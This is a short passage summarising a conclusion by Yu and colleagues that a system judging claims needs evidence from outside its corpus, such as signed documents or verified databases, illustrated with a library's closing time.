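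Yu and colleagues conclude that a system in this position needs evidence from outside the corpus, such as signed documents, information about who published a text, or a verified database. A document signed by the Harlow library would settle its closing time, because the library decides when it closes, but for most other questions a signature shows only who made the claim.
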